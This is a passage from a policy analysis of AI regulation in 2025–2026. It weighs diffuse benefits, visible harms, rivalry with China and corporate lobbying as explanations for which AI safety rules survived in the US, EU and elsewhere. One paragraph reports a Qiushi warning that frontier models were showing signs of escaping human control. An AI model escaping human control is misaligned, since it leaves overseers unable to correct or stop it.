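Some rules survived even though their benefits were diffuse. SB 53, RAISE and the European duties for general-purpose models all protect a public that can't tell who would be harmed. Who bore the costs explains more about which rules survived. Apart from Biden's order, governments mostly kept rules that burdened only a few companies and weakened rules that burdened many ordinary businesses. This is surprising because when a rule burdens only a few companies, each has a strong reason to lobby against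 it. But a billion-dollar developer can easily afford to write a safety report, and European lawmakers repeatedly cited the burden on smaller companies when they loosened the AI Act.

Visible harm helps to explain the nudification ban, but not SB 53, which California passed before any frontier model had caused a well-known accident. But after the Hugging Face break-in, visible harm changed the debate in Washington. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that senators from both parties were pressing for a vote on AI legislation. The next day, a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding standards (ARI, 2026).

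### Rivalry between states, or politics at home?

There is some evidence that governments changed their rules to compete. American officials wanted to lead in AI, British officials wanted growth, and European officials wanted lower costs. But a race to the bottom also requires companies to move, and none of these officials justified the changes by citing a developer that had moved abroad.

A simple race with China also doesn't explain the timing well. Competition did not ease in 2026. If anything, Chinese open models were a growing commercial threat, as Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Yet members of Congress proposed much stronger rules than a year earlier, and the administration that had revoked Biden's order was setting deadlines for safety audits. Accidents and public alarm explain that change better than rivalry does. The Chinese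 threat may also give American developers a commercial motive to support safety laws, since strict rules might burden their cheaper competitors.

China's official statements on AI safety also became stricter. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human control. Neither statement binds developers, but both weaken the argument that American restraint would give the lead to a country that doesn't care about safety.

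International rivalry did more damage through direct pressure. The Trump administration lobbied against implementing the EU's AI Act, and in February 2025 it threatened tariffs in response to foreign measures it thought discriminated against American technology companies. European governments that gave way would be doing so to protect their exports, whether or not any AI company planned to leave.

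Lobbying by companies best explains France's reversal on general-purpose models in 2023. Lobbying also helps explain why a preference for one standard does not always spread the strictest rules. A developer facing different laws in California, New York and Illinois can follow the strictest one everywhere, or it can ask Congress for a weaker law that replaces them all. Anthropic took the second approach in its draft.
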